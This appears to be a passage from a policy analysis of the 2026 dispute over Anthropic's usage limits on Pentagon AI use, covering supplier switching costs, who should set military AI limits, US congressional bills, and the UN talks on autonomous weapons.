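If three suppliers are approved but one is far ahead, the command can still switch suppliers in three months for $30 million. It would then have to use a weaker model for another 12 months until a rival catches up, which would cost it $4 million a month. Switching would cost $78 million in total, so the command accepts the restriction.

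| Case | Switching cost | Loss during the delay | Total | Restriction accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approved supplier | $40 million | 12 × $5 million = $60 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Three similar suppliers | $15 million | 3 × $5 million = $15 million | $30 million | No |
| Three suppliers, one far ahead | $15 million | $15 million + 12 × $4 million = $63 million | $78 million | Yes |

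In the last case, the lead has to continue for more than seven and a half months after the changeover before the cost of refusing, $30 million plus $4 million a month, exceeds the $60 million the forbidden use is worth. A one-month lead would raise that cost to only $34 million. If the leading model changes every month or faster, as Emil Michael thinks, few laboratories will keep a large enough lead for long enough to hold a buyer to terms it strongly dislikes.

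Three suppliers could protect a restriction if they all insisted on it, because the command would gain nothing by switching. In February, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every laboratory, which would have had a similar effect if they had all accepted the terms and kept to them. But competitors who agreed among themselves to refuse certain sales could run into antitrust law, and the Pentagon could still turn to open-weight models with permissive licenses.

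The inequality explains only whether a buyer signs. A buyer that expects nobody to notice a breach can sign the restriction, avoid the cost of switching suppliers and use the model as it likes. The Pentagon's behavior in 2026 is therefore somewhat puzzling, because it fought hard over two limits that Anthropic could not monitor. The most likely reasons are that its lawyers would have treated a signed limit as binding, that officials feared future versions of Claude would refuse more, and that they objected to a supplier setting limits at all. The first reason suggests that written terms can influence a government that takes its contracts seriously, even without inspections.

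### The example compared with 2026

Anthropic's two limits lasted while Claude was the main model on the Pentagon's classified systems, which fits the one-supplier case. The limits came under pressure when the department was preparing to bring in more suppliers, and OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The department then moved most of its classified work off Claude much faster than some users had predicted.

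OpenAI and Google then signed looser terms than Anthropic's. This is consistent with the example, which implies that terms loosen as suppliers become easier to replace, but two contracts, one known only through press reports, are not much evidence of a trend.

With its Mythos model, Anthropic resembles the supplier that is far ahead. Its clear technical lead helped it keep the National Security Agency (NSA) as a user during the dispute. It is unclear whether the lead also made the NSA accept limits it would otherwise have refused, because the terms of that access are not public.

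The example leaves out the government's power over its suppliers. An ordinary customer can only pay, bargain or leave, but Secretary Hegseth could also threaten to compel the supply of Claude and could designate its maker a supply chain risk. These powers make it riskier for a laboratory to hold out, so a government may defeat a restriction even when switching would be expensive. President Trump's order to stop using Claude came before anyone knew how long replacing it would take, which suggests the administration cared a great deal about winning the argument over who sets the limits.

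### Who should set the limits?

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's weapons limit mainly by arguing that makers know best what their models cannot do reliably. A laboratory sees its model fail in training and in a huge number of commercial conversations, so it may recognize a weakness that a military test would miss. The Pentagon can reply that it knows the mission, holds the classified data and tests each version itself. On this view, a maker should disclose a weakness and let the commander weigh it, as makers of other equipment do when they publish operating limits.

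The reply depends on the quality of the Pentagon's own testing. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the latest Pentagon budget request would cut the department's independent office for operational testing by two-thirds. If Congress approved the cut, the Pentagon would find it harder to replace a model maker's warnings with its own testing. The reliability argument does not apply to the surveillance limit, because better models make surveillance easier.

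Others object that elected governments, not companies, must decide on war. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, wrote that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people". He objected to a company embedding itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute's court brief added that a supplier that can withhold access or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

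Defenders of usage terms can answer that a company that declines one kind of sale is not making a decision about war. The Pentagon remained free to buy elsewhere, and its officials had agreed to Anthropic's limits. The case is harder when forces already depend on the supplier. If officials knew about a limit when they signed, commanders have time to plan around it, but a supplier that raised a new objection in the middle of an operation would be much harder to defend.

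Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also opposes leaving these decisions to companies, but for a different reason. She told The Intercept that private corporations were making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including targeting recommendations and the guardrails on a state's military use of AI. Her objection therefore applies both to a laboratory that loosens its safeguards at a government's request and to one that insists on keeping them. *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise calls on states to establish rules on autonomous weapons.

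The usual defense of company usage terms is that somebody has to set limits until states do. The dispute with Anthropic seems to have spurred legislators to act, despite the worry that company rules make them complacent. *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that within two weeks of the February deadline, Senator Adam Schiff was drafting a bill on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the two issues at the center of the dispute.

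Legal scholars such as Jessica Tillipman have stressed the limits of making military AI policy by contract. Outsiders rarely see a contract's full text, the people it protects usually cannot sue over a breach, and the parties can amend it in private. A contract also covers only one supplier, so when several suppliers' models run on the same network, the loosest contract may set the limit. If OpenAI's terms bar an analyst from tracing an American through purchased location data and Google's terms do not, the analyst can use Gemini instead.

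Contracts still have advantages over law. OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on purchased data within days of a public outcry, while Congress has left that gap in the law open for years. A contract can also set stricter limits than the law does. But an any-lawful-use clause gives up most of that advantage, because it permits whatever the law permits, including uses that no law specifically addresses.

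### Bills in Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026. It would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The secretary of defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security.

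In interviews with Responsible Statecraft, González said the bill's requirement of "appropriate" human judgment, a term it doesn't define, was a loophole that could make the law meaningless, while Klare considered the bill's exceptions very strict. Both could be right, since strict exceptions do little good if the basic duty is vague.

Several more bills followed in June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to launch them. Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force by autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. It would also require the Pentagon to keep records of how it selected targets for review after an attack, MeriTalk reported.

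Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the two Senate panels that handle defense spending and policy, wrote the most influential bill so far, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*. They presented it as a way to move quickly in competition with China and Russia while keeping human oversight (Coons and Reed, 2026). Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that it would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". This would turn Amodei's argument about reliability into a public rule, although whoever sets the threshold would have much of the power. The bill would also prohibit using military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States.

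The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of the Coons–Reed text in its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law and explain what human judgment requires in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

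Unlike usage terms, the draft would bind every supplier and survive a change of secretary. It would also produce records for investigators to examine, which no laboratory can demand now. It is weakest on surveillance, where it is less specific than the other Democratic proposals. It bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but does not include Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target one. It also does not discourage autonomous weapons in general, since the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

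Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the senators' efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Rules about autonomous weapons do not cover, for example, a strike that an officer approves based on a faulty AI summary.

The AI provisions have some support from both parties, because the committee's Republican majority accepted them, but they could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the committee's bill in July to protest the war with Iran; the 50 to 46 vote fell short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, and House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed voting law to it (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

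By mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text. POGO, a government watchdog, noted that the Senate could negotiate from the committee's draft even though the full chamber had never debated it. On October 22, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong AI limits. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, so a final bill is likely. But negotiators can remove any provision, and the separate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

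### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International rules are further away. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026, they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

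The members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

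The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays reports by Politico and NPR that Russia prevented formal negotiations all week, objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

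Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Most participating governments answered that this law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Supporters softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

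A group of willing states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. They would avoid Russia's veto, but the states that resisted in Geneva would probably stay out, so the treaty would not bind several of the countries most able to build autonomous weapons. A consensus text within the convention may require little of Russia or the United States, since both would have to accept it. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference.

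Even a binding protocol would cover only part of what Anthropic tried to prohibit. UN guidance, like the Pentagon's directive, defines autonomous weapons as systems that engage targets without human intervention. That definition excludes models that recommend targets to an officer and models that search purchased data about a country's own citizens.
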